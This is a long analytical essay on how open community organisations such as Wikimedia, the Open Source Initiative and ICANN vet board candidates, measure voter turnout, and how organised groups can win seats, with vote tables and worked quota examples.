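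More than 200 individuals and 20 Wikimedia organisations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many of them promised to boycott the vote. More than 100 editors signed a separate petition for reform. Despite the boycott, participation was roughly in line with earlier years. The voting system did not allow empty ballots, so anyone who stayed away in protest looked the same as someone who had forgotten to vote. Some editors instead posted requests to have their votes invalidated.

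*Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reports that Bobby Shabangu won a seat in the second round of counting with 2,258 votes. Michał Buczyński, who had 1,298 votes in the first round, won the other seat in the fifth round. Doronina announced that she was suspending most of her board activities until the end of the year.

Voters rejected only two of the fifteen applicants, out of seventeen, who did not get a seat. The eligibility check had already removed five, the affiliates six and the board two. The affiliates removed more applicants than the board did but caused less anger, probably because everyone knew beforehand that they would make a shortlist and how many names it would have.

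### The criteria proposed in July 2026

The board reviewed its process after the dispute and published new eligibility criteria for comment on 17 July 2026. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the criteria in full. Candidates would need an account at least four years old, up from about one year for editors under the 2025 rules. They would also have to complete an online course for prospective trustees before publishing their applications. People would be ineligible if the foundation or an affiliate had removed them for cause, or if they had left either one after inappropriate conduct.

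The largest change is a requirement for two years' experience, within the previous six, in at least one of these roles:

- a board member of the Wikimedia Foundation or its endowment
- a board member of another organisation at least a tenth of the foundation's size
- a holder of certain senior volunteer posts on a wiki, such as a member of an arbitration committee, which settles disputes between editors
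- the chair of an affiliate that employs full-time staff, or someone who has served two consecutive terms on its governing body or on that of a recognised regional or thematic hub
- a member of one of several Wikimedia committees, or an adviser to a committee of the board

Publishing the rule in advance would improve on 2025. Someone in Rasberry's position could find out before applying whether the board would accept their experience, and could cite the rule to argue their case if it did not. But the criteria would not have settled al-Taie's case, since she had served on several movement committees and might well have qualified. The criteria also do not rule out keeping the background check and interview, so the board could still reject an eligible candidate for poor judgement.

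They would also make the pool of candidates much smaller. Kolbe and colleagues point out that an ordinary community member who holds no office could not stand. A trustee seeking another term would qualify by having been a trustee. Editors elect people to some of the other qualifying posts, which gives the community some control over who becomes eligible, but an adviser to a board committee presumably needs the board's approval. An editor who has stayed out of the foundation's committees because they dislike how it works would have to hold an office for two years before they could oppose it in an election.

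Editors found a loophole within days. One reader of The Signpost promised to support almost any active administrator who applied to become a "bureaucrat", a volunteer who can grant certain user rights, since that post would count as qualifying experience. Another noted that becoming a bureaucrat is much easier on some smaller wikis. The two-year requirement would slow this down, but the post might still fill with people who wanted it only to qualify for the ballot.

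The criteria were still a proposal in early August, when another reader noted that the board expected to refine them. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that the board had adopted them.

### The OSI excludes three candidates after the vote

The OSI's 2025 election was more bitter than its earlier ones because of a dispute over the definition of open-source AI that the organisation had published in October 2024. Many free-software developers thought the definition was too weak. Bradley Kuhn, who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, and Richard Fontana, a lawyer and former OSI director, ran on a joint platform calling for its repeal.

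The first argument was about the nomination deadline. Luke Faraone, a Debian developer who supported the platform, applied at about 9 p.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The OSI said nominations had closed at 11:59 p.m. UTC, or 3:59 p.m. Pacific, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative*, which made Faraone about five hours late. The OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, admitted that the public web page gave no time zone. But she said everyone qualified to stand had received several emails that did, and an extension would be unfair to the other candidates, as quoted in FOSS Force's *osi to faraone too friggin bad* (2025).

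Chad Whitacre, a rival candidate, supported her on part of this. In *luke missed the memo*, he reproduced an OSI email of 14 February that gave the deadline in UTC and several other time zones. Kuhn replied in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* that only one of at least three emails had given the full time, and that the nomination form still worked after the cutoff. The OSI was entitled to enforce its deadline, but by leaving the time zone off its website and the form open, it gave people good reason to think they were not late.

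A second mistake made the first one worse. Until 3 March the OSI had advertised two seats for individual members and one for affiliates, when there should have been one for individual members and two for affiliates. Kuhn explained that Debian, an OSI affiliate, had nominated nobody to avoid running a candidate against him, but would have nominated Faraone a week early if it had known about the second affiliate seat. In *OSI’s board of directors in 2025* (2025), a participant in the OSI's own forum agreed that the error affected the fairness of the election, but complained that the reformers had caused a lot of heated argument. The OSI corrected the error after nominations had closed and did not reopen them.

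Voting ended at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 17 March. *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* (Kuhn, 2025) reports that the OSI emailed candidates an hour later, asking them to sign its board agreement. The reformers wanted to narrow the agreement's promise to support board decisions publicly. The email went to the eleven candidates who were not already directors and gave them 47 hours, according to a petition quoted in FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025). Bentley Hensel did not check his email in time, and Kuhn and Fontana returned signed but altered agreements. The OSI excluded all three from the count.

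The OSI announced that Ruth Suehle and the incumbent, Carlo Piana, had won the affiliate seats and that McCoy Smith had won the individual seat. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* notes that Piana had helped write the disputed AI definition. Affiliates cast 48 ballots, one of them empty, and individual members cast 159, including 11 empty ones.

When a candidate is removed from a ranked ballot, the vote passes to the voter's next choice, if there is one. A ballot with Fontana first and Whitacre second would have counted for Whitacre. But a ballot that ranked only excluded candidates would have been left blank. This may explain some of the blank ballots, although voters sometimes submit them deliberately. The published totals therefore cannot show how much support the excluded candidates had.

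The OSI argues that a director must accept the board's agreement to take a seat, so counting votes for someone who refuses might produce a winner whom the board would then reject. It set the same deadline for every newcomer and applied it before announcing any result, which is fairer than changing the conditions for a winner it disliked. One member who defended the OSI in replies to its announcement thought it had been unlucky to face such adversarial candidates, though it had made its own position harder with mistakes.

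Kuhn and Fontana's case is mostly about timing. They said the candidates' orientation had led them to expect that only winners would sign the agreement, and that they could discuss their objections to it if they won. By the time the OSI told them otherwise, voters could no longer switch to another candidate. Ian Kelling, who had voted for Fontana and helped write a similar agreement for the Free Software Foundation, said in *Really horrible from OSI* (Kelling, 2025) that his organisation did not make new directors sign before joining or disqualify candidates over inflexible deadlines.

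FOSS Force went further and argued that the OSI had moved the signing forward to stop the reformers, who would have to withdraw or accept limits on what they could say. Its writer had signed the petition against the OSI and offered no evidence from inside the OSI that it had planned this. Kuhn himself had attributed the earlier problems to innocent error, but he did so two weeks before the email about the agreement.

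Kuhn and Fontana were right about timing, and the Open Source Initiative nearly conceded this in a review published that April. It said it should have checked before voting began whether candidates were eligible and ready to serve. It planned to ask future candidates to sign an agreement when they were nominated, but never tried this because it cancelled the next election.

Kelling and Aaron Wolf, another free-software advocate, led the petition asking the OSI to publish the full results. Sammy Fung, who represented a Hong Kong affiliate, had also asked for the original figures. Publishing them would have shown members whether the exclusions changed who won. Kuhn (2025) wrote in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that the OSI was still withholding the results that July. Early in 2026 he said he still did not know how many votes he had received. He also said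 he could have accepted it if the OSI had published the count and then openly declined to appoint the winners.

### Whether directors should vet their challengers

Somebody has to check candidates for a board with legal duties. Voters cannot order a background check, and they would not normally see the results of one. Directors probably fail in their own duty of care if they knowingly appoint someone who has a serious undisclosed conflict of interest or whom the law bars from serving.

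The argument that board members must be able to do the work supports a milder kind of check. The Open Source Initiative found in earlier elections that some candidates were unprepared, so it held information sessions and shared board materials with candidates. It considered these a success because candidates could decide for themselves whether to run. This approach leaves the decision to the candidates and then the voters, whereas an interview about discernment leaves it to the board.

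Safety is also a serious concern, since al-Taie said she had been harassed after the press coverage. But Wikimedia moved the vetting forward only after the finalists' names were public and the article had appeared, and removing her drew still more attention. To protect candidates, the foundation would have had to finish its checks before publishing any names. Wikimedia Deutschland similarly suggested vetting people before the affiliates chose a shortlist. The affiliates could then have filled all six places with people who would reach the ballot.

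Wikimedia's best argument for vetting candidates before the vote was that the board might otherwise have to overrule the voters. Overruling them would be painful, but it would also put useful pressure on the board, which would have to justify rejecting someone with a known number of votes. If the board removes the same person before the vote, nobody can tell how many voters it has disappointed, so it is under less pressure to have a good reason. Early vetting therefore needs tighter rules than a refusal after the count.

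Vetting by incumbents is open to objection even when they act in good faith. Rasberry wanted the Wikimedia Foundation to release more information, and Kuhn wanted the OSI to withdraw a policy and rewrite its board agreement. In both cases, the people assessing the candidate had helped make the decisions the candidate was criticising. Kuhn recalled one of the OSI's leaders telling candidates at an orientation session that anyone who could not agree to certain things should withdraw and serve elsewhere. The speaker may have meant this as practical advice about serving on a board, but for a candidate running to change those things, it amounted to an instruction not to run.

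The conflict was milder at Wikimedia in one respect. Two of the three trustees on the Governance Committee had been selected through the community's process, and one of those two, Shani Evenstein Sigalov, was leaving the board and so was not protecting her seat. The full board's decision was unanimous, so community-selected trustees supported it. They may have seen something in the files that would have persuaded most editors. But trustees who work together for years can also come to share a view of what a sensible colleague is like, however they were selected. The conflict was more direct at the OSI, because Piana was a sitting director and Kuhn was running for one of the same two seats.

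The governance working group redesigning the OSI's process has a similar problem, because none of its six original members is a candidate the OSI turned away. They included Piana and Suehle, the two affiliate winners of the disputed election, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2026). Another member, Anne-Marie Scott, was one of two directors who offered to stay on until October because there would be no spring election.

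Incumbents can reasonably apply rules that leave them little discretion, such as a minimum age or a ban on holding two conflicting jobs, as long as they publish them before nominations open. They should not be the final judges of temperament, reputation or loyalty. If a concern does not legally bar a candidate, incumbents could ask the candidate for permission to publish it and let voters weigh it. Rasberry had already given that permission.

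A board can also help voters judge candidates without removing any. The OpenStreetMap Foundation supports a free world map made mostly by volunteers. Candidates for its 2026 board nominated themselves, and an election facilitator wrote the official questions based on community proposals, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Foundation/AGM2026/Election to Board/Answers and manifestos* (2026). The page says it lists candidates in the order they came forward, which removes one reason to suspect the organisers. Kuhn had complained that the OSI's voter guide put the incumbent first in the affiliate race without explaining the order.

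### James Heilman's vetting panel

James Heilman, a former Wikimedia trustee, proposed moving oversight of who can stand from the board to an independent group elected by the community. The group's members would sign non-disclosure agreements, and the foundation's lawyers and its trust and safety staff would give them the details of each case. Other trustees had removed Heilman from the board about ten years earlier. Heilman attributes the removal partly to having pushed for openness about a project called the Knowledge Engine.

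The panel would address the main complaint of 2025, that editors had to take the trustees' word about evidence they could not see. Its members could read the confidential material, and they would not have made the policies that candidates wanted to change. They could tell voters whether a removal was justified without publishing the file. Voters who thought the panel too compliant could replace its members.

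But the panel would depend on the foundation for its information. The lawyers and safety staff who would decide what to put in the file work for executives whom the board supervises. To be independent in practice, panel members would need to hear from the candidate directly and be able to order their own checks. They would also handle sensitive material about other volunteers, so the foundation would want to vet them too. If the board did that vetting, the original problem would return one step earlier. It would be safer to limit the requirements for panel members to a few facts, such as identity and the absence of a serious conduct sanction.

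ICANN's experience suggests that independence does not ensure consistent decisions. *NomCom2 Implementation Planning Team* reports that an outside review found ICANN's nominating committee did not always evaluate candidates consistently. The reviewers recommended that a consultant screen all board candidates first and give the committee blinded assessments. ICANN lists separate recommendations to limit most committee members to two two-year terms and give them a job description that stresses independence. A Wikimedia panel would need similar rules and probably written standards, since elected volunteers are no more likely than trustees to agree on what good judgement means.

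Because the vote is advisory, the board could still refuse to appoint someone the panel had cleared and the voters had chosen. Heilman's panel would only advise the board unless the trustees committed in advance to accepting its decisions, except where the law forbids an appointment. The board invited specific ideas for reform in October 2025, but the criteria it published the following July do not include an independent panel.

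## Who votes and who does not

The Wikimedia Foundation (2021) counted 6,873 votes in that year's election for four trustees. The voters were a tenth of the eligible editors, or about three people for every million devices that reached Wikipedia in a month. Supporters and critics of a user seat can usually each choose a comparison that favors their view.

### Three denominators

Turnout can be calculated as a share of everyone who uses the technology, or only of the people eligible to vote, such as editors with enough edits or fans who have donated. Some organisations also ask eligible people to register, and then count only those who finish registering. The same number of votes gives a higher percentage when the group is smaller. Facebook based its 30% threshold on all its users, which largely explains why no vote came near it.

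Turnout in ICANN's 2000 direct election varies widely depending on the group it is measured against. Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join, so nearly every internet user was a potential voter. The *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, from the Carter Center, an American nonprofit that observes elections, puts their number in the hundreds of millions. About 158,000 people completed the first stage of registration, 76,183 activated their memberships, and 34,035 voted. Turnout was 44.7% of activated members but 21.5% of those who completed the first stage. If there were 300 million potential voters, about one in 9,000 voted.

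Some of the people who did not vote had tried to join. ICANN expected at most about 20,000 registrations and built its system for that number. A late surge, mainly from Asia and the Pacific, overwhelmed the server for several days, and an unknown number of people gave up. Those who registered had to wait for a PIN by post and then enter it on the website. ICANN addressed every letter in the Latin alphabet, and undelivered letters were still coming back long after the election, especially from China. Other applicants presumably lost interest. Bad entries explain a little of the gap, since ICANN later counted 143,806 valid records rather than 158,000. The 44.7% covers only people who had completed all these steps, so it overstates participation among everyone who tried to join.

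Votes also carried very different weights. Each of five regions elected one director. Turnout among activated members ranged from 32% in North America to 48% in Europe, but 17,745 people voted in the Asia-Pacific region and 130 in Africa, so an African vote counted for about 136 times as much as an Asia-Pacific one. The committee that designed the system assumed that later worldwide elections for four more seats would restore some balance, but ICANN abolished the elected seats before holding those elections.

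### Turnout compared

Turnout varies widely at other organisations with elected boards. The GNOME Foundation's *Preliminary Results* (2025) list 131 valid ballots from 233 registered voters at a nonprofit that supports a desktop for Linux computers. Intersect's *Board Election Results* (2026) report 139 voters, a quarter of the eligible paying members of an organisation built around the Cardano blockchain. Turnout at Opencast, an open-source system for recording lectures, was little more than 5%, which its *2025 Board elections* (2025) called a disaster. Turnout was highest of these at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes access to the internet and lets its local chapters vote as bodies. Of 121 eligible chapters, 113 took part, according to Biaou (2025) in *Final Results of the 2025 Internet Society Board of Trustees Elections*.

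| Election | Who counted as eligible | Eligible voters | Ballots | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, 2017 | Editors who met activity rules | About 57,000 | 5,120 | 9.0% |
| Wikimedia, 2021 | Editors who met activity rules | 67,838 | 6,873 | 10.1% |
| Wikimedia, 2022 | Editors who met activity rules | 67,574 | 5,957 | 8.8% |
| Wikimedia, 2024 | Editors who met activity rules | No figure | About 6,000 | About 9% if the electorate had not changed |
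| Wikimedia, 2025 | Editors who met activity rules | No figure | Roughly 3,600 to 6,800 (estimate) | 5% to 10% if the electorate had not changed |
| ICANN, 2000 | People who registered and activated | 76,183 | 34,035 | 44.7% |
| Organization for Transformative Works, 2024 | Members, who join by donating | About 15,000 | 3,415 | 22.8% |
| Organization for Transformative Works, 2025 | Members, who join by donating | 15,138 | 2,197 | 14.5% |
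| Django, vote for the 2025 board | Individual Members | No figure | No figure | 55% |
| Django, vote for the 2026 board | Individual Members | No figure | No figure | 50.2% |
| GNOME, 2025 | Registered foundation members | 233 | 131 | 56.2% |
| Intersect, September 2026 | Paying members | About 560 | 139 | 25% |
| Opencast, 2025 | Community members entitled to vote | No figure | No figure | A little over 5% |
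| Internet Society chapters, 2025 | Local chapters | 121 | 113 | 93.4% |

Meta-Wiki's *Wikimedia Foundation elections/2024/Announcement/Results (long version)* (2024) gives only a rounded total for 2024. The total for 2025 is harder to establish, because The Wikipedian's account gives no number and was written while voting was still open.

The winners' votes, which Oltrepier and colleagues reported, allow a rough estimate of turnout. With two seats to fill, the quota was just over a third of the ballots. Shabangu met it with 2,258 votes, so the count included at most about 6,800 ballots at that point. None of those 2,258 ballots could also be among Buczyński's 1,298 first choices, so there were at least 3,556 ballots. This range is consistent with either an ordinary year or a boycott that cut turnout by a third, and only the full count could settle which it was.

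The drop is much clearer at the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which recorded more than a third fewer ballots in 2025 than in 2024, while its electorate stayed at about 15,000. The OTW gave no cause. A reader who replied to the announcement suspected Google's spam filters and had found the election email just in time to vote. Only three candidates ran that year, which may also have made the vote seem less important.

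### Why the OSI has no reliable turnout figure

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has published membership totals and vote totals. A participant in the forum thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025* used them to calculate turnout. The participant's table lists 164 individual votes and 1,000 members for 2022, 194 votes and 2,800 members for 2023, and 158 votes and 5,000 members for 2024. Turnout appears to fall from 16.4% to 3.2% in two years.

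The same participant then noticed the flaw: the membership totals probably include Basic members, who pay nothing and cannot vote. If 500 of the 5,000 members could vote, turnout was about 32%, which would be respectable, but if 2,500 could, it was about 6%. The OSI must have a list of eligible voters to send out ballots, so it could presumably publish the number.

The number of individual voters hardly changed while the membership grew fivefold, so free sign-up did not lead many people to vote. The OSI's criticism that its elections represented only a small group is fair in the sense that fewer than 200 people voted. The published figures do not show whether those voters were a small part of the electorate.

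### Why Wikimedia's vote fell in 2022

The number of voters in Wikimedia's board elections fell by 916, or 13%, between 2021 and 2022, although the number of eligible editors barely changed. It was the first significant drop since 2013. Most of the loss came from language communities where turnout had been unusually high, according to an analysis of the two elections.

The analysis grouped the thirty largest communities, which had 84% of eligible voters, by turnout. Median turnout fell from 19.3% to 12.6% in the highest group, rose from 7.95% to 8.2% in the middle group, and fell from 5.9% to 5.4% in the lowest. In 2021, seven of the larger communities had turnouts above 15%. Catalan had the highest at 36%, and Ukrainian and Polish each had 22%. In 2022, only Arabic and Polish were above 15%.

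Twelve of the thirty communities lost more than twenty voters each, for a total of 870. The English, Chinese and Hebrew communities made notable gains, adding 194 voters between them. These figures come from the election statistics, but the reasons the analysis gives for the changes are, by its own description, partly educated guesses.

Its main explanation is that people turn out for candidates from their own community. Nineteen candidates stood in 2021 and only six in 2022. The Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and French communities all had a candidate in the first election and together had 399 fewer voters in the second. English and Hebrew, counted in the analysis as home communities of new candidates, gained 150. Turnout also seemed to drop in Indian languages, which had gone from four candidates to none, although the analysis included only spot checks there.

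The pattern is suggestive, but Polish Wikipedia does not fit it. It had a candidate in 2022 and still lost 99 of its 280 voters, a fall the analysis could not explain. Of the five communities listed in the analysis as having candidates in 2021, only the Italian one was among the seven with turnouts above 15%. So local candidates do not explain why Catalan or Ukrainian turnout had been so high.

Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024) reported in *One election's end, another election's beginning* that twelve candidates ran for four seats in the 2024 election. There were twice as many candidates as in 2022 but about the same number of voters, so a larger field evidently does not bring out more voters by itself. Where the candidates come from could still matter, and if it does, the affiliates' practice of cutting the list before the vote probably lowers turnout somewhat.

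The second explanation for the fall in voters is a change in outreach. In 2021 a volunteer promoted the election heavily among Catalan editors, somebody did very basic outreach in Japanese, and the Czech chapter supported the vote. None of this happened again in 2022, and the three communities lost 80, 77 and 52 voters respectively. The Chinese community gained 44, which the analysis attributed to new outreach by foundation staff. The net loss of 165 voters across the four communities is 18% of the total fall.

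These numbers are also correlations, since outreach was not randomly assigned to communities. But the Catalan case is persuasive because the community was small and the change was large: 125 of its 344 eligible editors voted in 2021, and 45 voted a year later. If the volunteer's work explains most of that difference, it affected turnout there more than anything the foundation did.

The analysis also attributed the loss of 89 Ukrainian voters to the war, which is very likely right. It attributed the loss of 41 German voters to a smaller electorate, but German turnout also fell, from 11.3% to 10.9%, which accounts for about half of the loss. Finally, it suggested that volunteers may have been excited in 2021 to have the first election in four years and had less energy for another a year later, but this would be difficult to test after the event.

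For the 2021 campaign, Wikimedia Foundation staff recruited volunteers who translated messages into as many as 61 languages and held conversations in more than 50. In their own assessment of the campaign, the staff reported 1,753 more voters than in 2017, and voters from 214 wikis, up from 175. Turnout rose by only 1.1 percentage points, to 10.1%, short of the staff's goal of 20%. The published assessment carries a notice that its neutrality is disputed, and its figures cannot separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of a four-year wait. Even with this much outreach, nine in ten eligible editors did not vote, so it is hard to believe that ignorance of the election was the only obstacle.

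### Why small electorates vote more

GNOME's and Django's members each voted at more than five times the rate of Wikimedia's editors. *2025 DSF Board Election Results* (thibaudcolas, 2024) reports that Django's 55% turnout was the highest in recent results, and the Django Software Foundation considered the following year's 50.2% good as well.

Much of the difference in turnout comes from how people become eligible to vote. Someone who applies to join a software foundation has already shown an interest in how it works, whereas a Wikipedia editor qualifies by editing and may never have heard of the board. Members of a small foundation are also more likely to know the candidates personally, and each vote is more likely to decide the result. When the voters are organisations, as at the Internet Society, casting the ballot is usually someone's job.

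Membership rules can raise turnout without any more people voting. Suppose a project has 1,000 members and 100 of them vote, for a turnout of 10%. The project then requires members to renew each year, and 800 non-voters let their membership lapse. If the same 100 people vote in the next election, turnout is 50%. The project may have good reasons for requiring renewal, but the higher turnout does not mean that its board represents more people.

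A small electorate doesn't guarantee a high turnout either. Opencast's members confirmed two new directors and every sitting one, which suggests that there was little to decide. Intersect had eleven candidates and only about 560 paying members, yet three-quarters of them did not vote. Paying a fee is evidently a weaker sign of commitment to an organisation's governance than one might expect, and the OTW's figures for donors also suggest this.

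These electorates are narrow. GNOME's 131 voters chose directors for software that a great many people use without contributing to it. Wikimedia's 2021 election had lower turnout than GNOME's, 10% against 56%, but more than fifty times as many people voted, from over 200 wikis.

### Whether voters resemble non-voters

Low turnout would matter less if voters and non-voters wanted much the same things. No published survey appears to compare the two groups in any of these elections. In 2021 Wikimedia's staff recommended investigating why eligible editors abstain. During outreach they had formed the impression that some people in newer communities felt too poorly informed about the movement's governance to take part, and that there was apathy in the United States.

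A large number of voters does not prevent bias. A random sample of 1,000 editors would usually come within about three percentage points of a candidate's true support. An election with 6,000 voters can be off by far more, because people decide for themselves whether to vote. Suppose 40% of eligible editors prefer Ana and the rest prefer Ben. If 16% of Ana's supporters vote and only 6% of Ben's do, turnout is 10% and Ana wins with 64% of the vote.

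High turnout reduces this problem. If the gap between the two camps is still ten percentage points, but 56% of Ana's supporters and 46% of Ben's vote, turnout is 50%. Ana then gets about 45% of the vote and Ben wins, as most editors wanted. The gap in the example is plausible, since Catalan editors voted at seven times the rate of Japanese ones in 2021.

Wikimedia's figures allow voters to be compared with eligible editors only by language. English Wikipedia editors made up about 34% of eligible editors in 2021 but cast only 27% of the votes. In 2022, when turnout was lower, they made up about 35% and cast 33%. Polish editors were over-represented in both years, but less so in 2022. Both groups' shares of the vote were therefore more proportionate in the election with fewer voters. Japanese editors became more under-represented, falling from about half their proportionate share of the votes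 to less than a third.

The 2021 figures are also weak because staff could see only the wiki where a voter had first created an account, and some voters will have moved to another since. The 2022 figures may well have the same problem. Language is also a poor guide to opinions. Two English-speaking editors may disagree about everything the board does, and turnout by wiki cannot show which of them did not vote.

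Greater participation in 2021 did not produce the regional diversity on the board that staff had hoped for. Voters came from more wikis than before, and over half of the nineteen candidates came from outside North America and Western Europe. Staff thought STV had brought candidates from other regions closer to winning. They also noted that ranking was unfamiliar in many countries and that the voting software made it hard to rank a long list of candidates, which may have discouraged some people from voting or from using their later choices.

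The views of people who comment on an organisation's affairs are not a reliable guide to the views of non-voters. Before the 2024 vote, the board had refused to ratify the Movement Charter, a proposed agreement on how Wikimedia should govern itself, and many people predicted that voters would punish Victoria Doronina and Lorenzo Losa for supporting the refusal. Bri and colleagues quote a mailing-list member who pointed out that both had been re-elected. The 6,000 voters seem to have been less angry than the people posting on the discussion lists. Nobody knows whether the other 60,000 or so eligible editors were even less angry or had simply not heard of the charter.

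### Whether low turnout makes a seat illegitimate

Critics say that a director cannot claim to speak for users when only one in ten eligible voters took part in the election. Stuart Lynn made a similar argument when ICANN abandoned direct elections. The complaint is strongest when a director invokes "the community" to win an argument with management, because an executive can reasonably ask how many people that is. Low turnout also makes it easier for an organised group to win a seat.

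If Wikimedia ended its vote, the trustees would pick their own colleagues, and about a dozen people would replace about 6,000 voters. People who didn't vote have not asked for that. They may be satisfied, busy, or unable to tell the candidates apart, and still want to be able to remove a trustee when something goes badly wrong. The right to vote has some value to them even in years when they do not use it.

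The Carter Center observer judged ICANN's election by a test borrowed from national politics. Under that test, registration errors invalidate an election only if officials excluded people deliberately or the errors left a list of voters that no longer substantially represented the whole electorate. He concluded that the registration was seriously flawed but valid, and that the elected directors added to ICANN's legitimacy. He disclosed that he had sat on the committee that designed the election. The second part of his test is harder to apply than the first, because he had no real way of knowing whether the 76,183 people who activated their memberships resembled the hundreds of millions of other potential voters.

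Still, he was right to care about why people are missing from the vote. An editor who sees the notice and ignores it has chosen not to vote, and it would be odd to let that choice cancel everyone else's vote. But an applicant who spent days failing to reach ICANN's server did not choose to be left out, and neither did the volunteers at Wikimedia's affiliates who organise events but had too few edits to qualify in 2021. Staff also found that the Elections Committee had struck out 78 votes that year without explaining why, and that about seven of them were apparently valid. Unexplained exclusions are more worrying than low turnout, even though seven votes could hardly have changed the result.

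A minimum turnout rule can give a candidate's opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose an election among 1,000 members is valid only if at least 200 vote, and a candidate has 150 supporters and 80 opponents. If all of them vote, turnout is 230 and the candidate wins. If the opponents stay home, turnout is only 150 and the election fails.

Debian, whose developers elect a project leader rather than a board, avoids this by requiring a minimum number of voters to prefer a candidate to "none of the above". Opponents cannot defeat a candidate by not voting, because only voters in favour count towards this minimum. It is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, so it grows much more slowly than the electorate. Debian (2025) reports a minimum of just over 48, which implies 1,030 developers. All four candidates passed easily, with between 225 and 318 voters preferring them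 to "none of the above".

ICANN had set a different kind of minimum, requiring at least 5,000 people on its worldwide voter list, and the list reached fifteen times that number. The rule ensured a large electorate overall but not in Africa, where 321 people activated their memberships. Requiring a minimum level of support in each region would have tested whether each director had a real following. But that minimum would have had to be very low in Africa, or the region with the fewest voters would have had no elected director.

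## Organised groups and capture

In Wikimedia's 2022 election, any 1,986 voters who agreed on a candidate could have filled one of the two open seats, however everyone else voted. That is a third of those who voted but only 2.9% of those eligible. When turnout is low, a small group can win a seat if its members vote.

### How few votes can win a seat

The figure of 1,986 is the Droop quota for a seat under STV. It is just over a third of the 5,957 ballots that editors cast for two seats. If all 67,574 eligible editors had voted, the quota would have been 22,525.

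This assumes that the group's members were going to vote anyway. Organisers usually have to recruit people who would not otherwise have voted, and each new ballot raises the quota a little. A group would have needed 2,979 new voters, or 4.4% of eligible editors, in addition to the 5,957 who voted, to be sure of a seat. That is half as many again as it would have needed if its members were already voting, but still a small fraction of the number required at full turnout.

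Only 130 people voted for the African region's seat in ICANN's 2000 election. Nii Quaynor won with 67 votes, one more than the quota. A medium-sized company could have supplied that many votes from its own staff if they had registered in time.

An employer, an activist club or a trade association also has advantages that a candidate with scattered support lacks: a mailing list, people who already trust it, and somebody whose job is to send reminders. The volunteer who promoted Wikimedia's 2021 election among Catalan editors had some of the same advantages, and nobody called that capture. Capture means that an organised group controls seats and has different aims from the users those seats are meant to represent. Vote totals can show that a group was organised, but they provide little evidence of its aims.

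### Who mobilised whom in ICANN's 2000 election

ICANN's direct election is the best test of these worries, because almost anyone could register and large organisations tried hard to win. The fullest account is the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), in which ten research teams examined the election region by region. The teams favoured elected seats, and three people who wrote regional chapters had stood as candidates and lost, but the study is quite critical of the campaigns.

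The study describes ICANN's five single-seat regions as a structural protection against capture, since even a well-organised group would struggle to win in all of them. But according to the Carter Center's observer, the committee that designed the election was not persuaded by this argument and cared more about meeting a bylaw on geographic diversity and giving every region a voice.

| Region | Votes cast | Votes for a majority | Winner | Winner's votes |
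|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 130 | 66 | Nii Quaynor, head of a Ghanaian internet company | 67 |
| Asia-Pacific | 17,745 | 8,873 | Masanobu Katoh, a manager at Fujitsu | 13,913 |
| Europe | 11,309 | 5,655 | Andy Mueller-Maguhn, spokesman for a German hackers' club | Almost 6,000 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 | 702 | Ivan Moura Campos, head of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee | 946 |
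| North America | 3,449 | 1,725 | Karl Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco | 1,075, then won on transfers |

The largest campaign was in Japan. Jun Murai was ICANN's only Japanese director, and people in the Japanese internet industry feared that the country would lose its place on the board if he resigned. JPNIC, the country's network information centre, proposed a campaign body called the Japan ICANN Forum, which the telecommunications ministry strongly supported. Many of the forum's member companies emailed their employees to encourage them to register, and later told them how to vote and for whom.

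The forum also built a public website in Japanese with detailed instructions for registering, and a banner on Yahoo! Japan's front page sent people there. The campaign warned that Japan might have no representative on the board and that this would endanger the national interest. Japan had 338 registered members on 22 May 2000 and 38,931 on 31 July. Asia-Pacific was the only region where members most often said they had heard about the election at work, although nearly half did not answer the question.

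Other countries responded in kind. China had 71 registered members on 19 July and 28,732 a week later, a surge that overwhelmed ICANN's server. According to the study, China's network information centre had probably organised a campaign, which included a prize draw for a free computer. Few of the Chinese registrants activated their memberships, perhaps because letters went astray or many people had been more interested in the computer. Lulin Gao, the leading Chinese candidate, received 1,750 votes.

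The Japanese campaign also affected who could stand. Members could put their own candidates on the ballot by collecting endorsements from 2% of the activated members in their region, so the threshold rose as more people joined from Japan. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements, which was 2% of the region's 38,246 members, but ICANN had set the minimum at 768. The study found no explanation for the difference. Yukika Matsumoto, whom civil-society groups in Japan, Korea and Australia supported as an alternative to Katoh, also fell short.

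Japanese civil-society groups objected at ICANN's Yokohama meeting that companies and the ministry were mobilising voters from the top down. Members of the forum said afterwards that they had read the rules beforehand and found nothing against it. Their defence had some merit, because Japanese companies and unions had until recently told their employees and members how to vote in ordinary elections too, and many people had considered this acceptable. But an employee who gets voting instructions from an employer is in a weaker position than a club member who gets a recommendation from the club, even if nobody checks the ballot.

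Germany also dominated its region, by different means. Its registrations rose from 4,107 in May to 20,475 at the end of July, more than the rest of Europe combined. The Chaos Computer Club, an established group of hackers concerned with civil liberties, had a following among German internet users, and *Spiegel Online* ran a campaign about the election that other news outlets copied. The effect of the coverage is uncertain, because the articles drew fewer readers than *Spiegel Online*'s other stories and became less frequent towards the end of the registration period, when most people signed up.

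Mueller-Maguhn, the club's spokesman, won 52% of the European vote, and another German, Jeanette Hofmann, came second with 20%. Both had reached the ballot through members' endorsements, while ICANN's nominating committee had chosen the other five candidates. Many Europeans the researchers interviewed thought the committee had packed the ballot with corporate candidates, and this belief probably helped the two it had not nominated.

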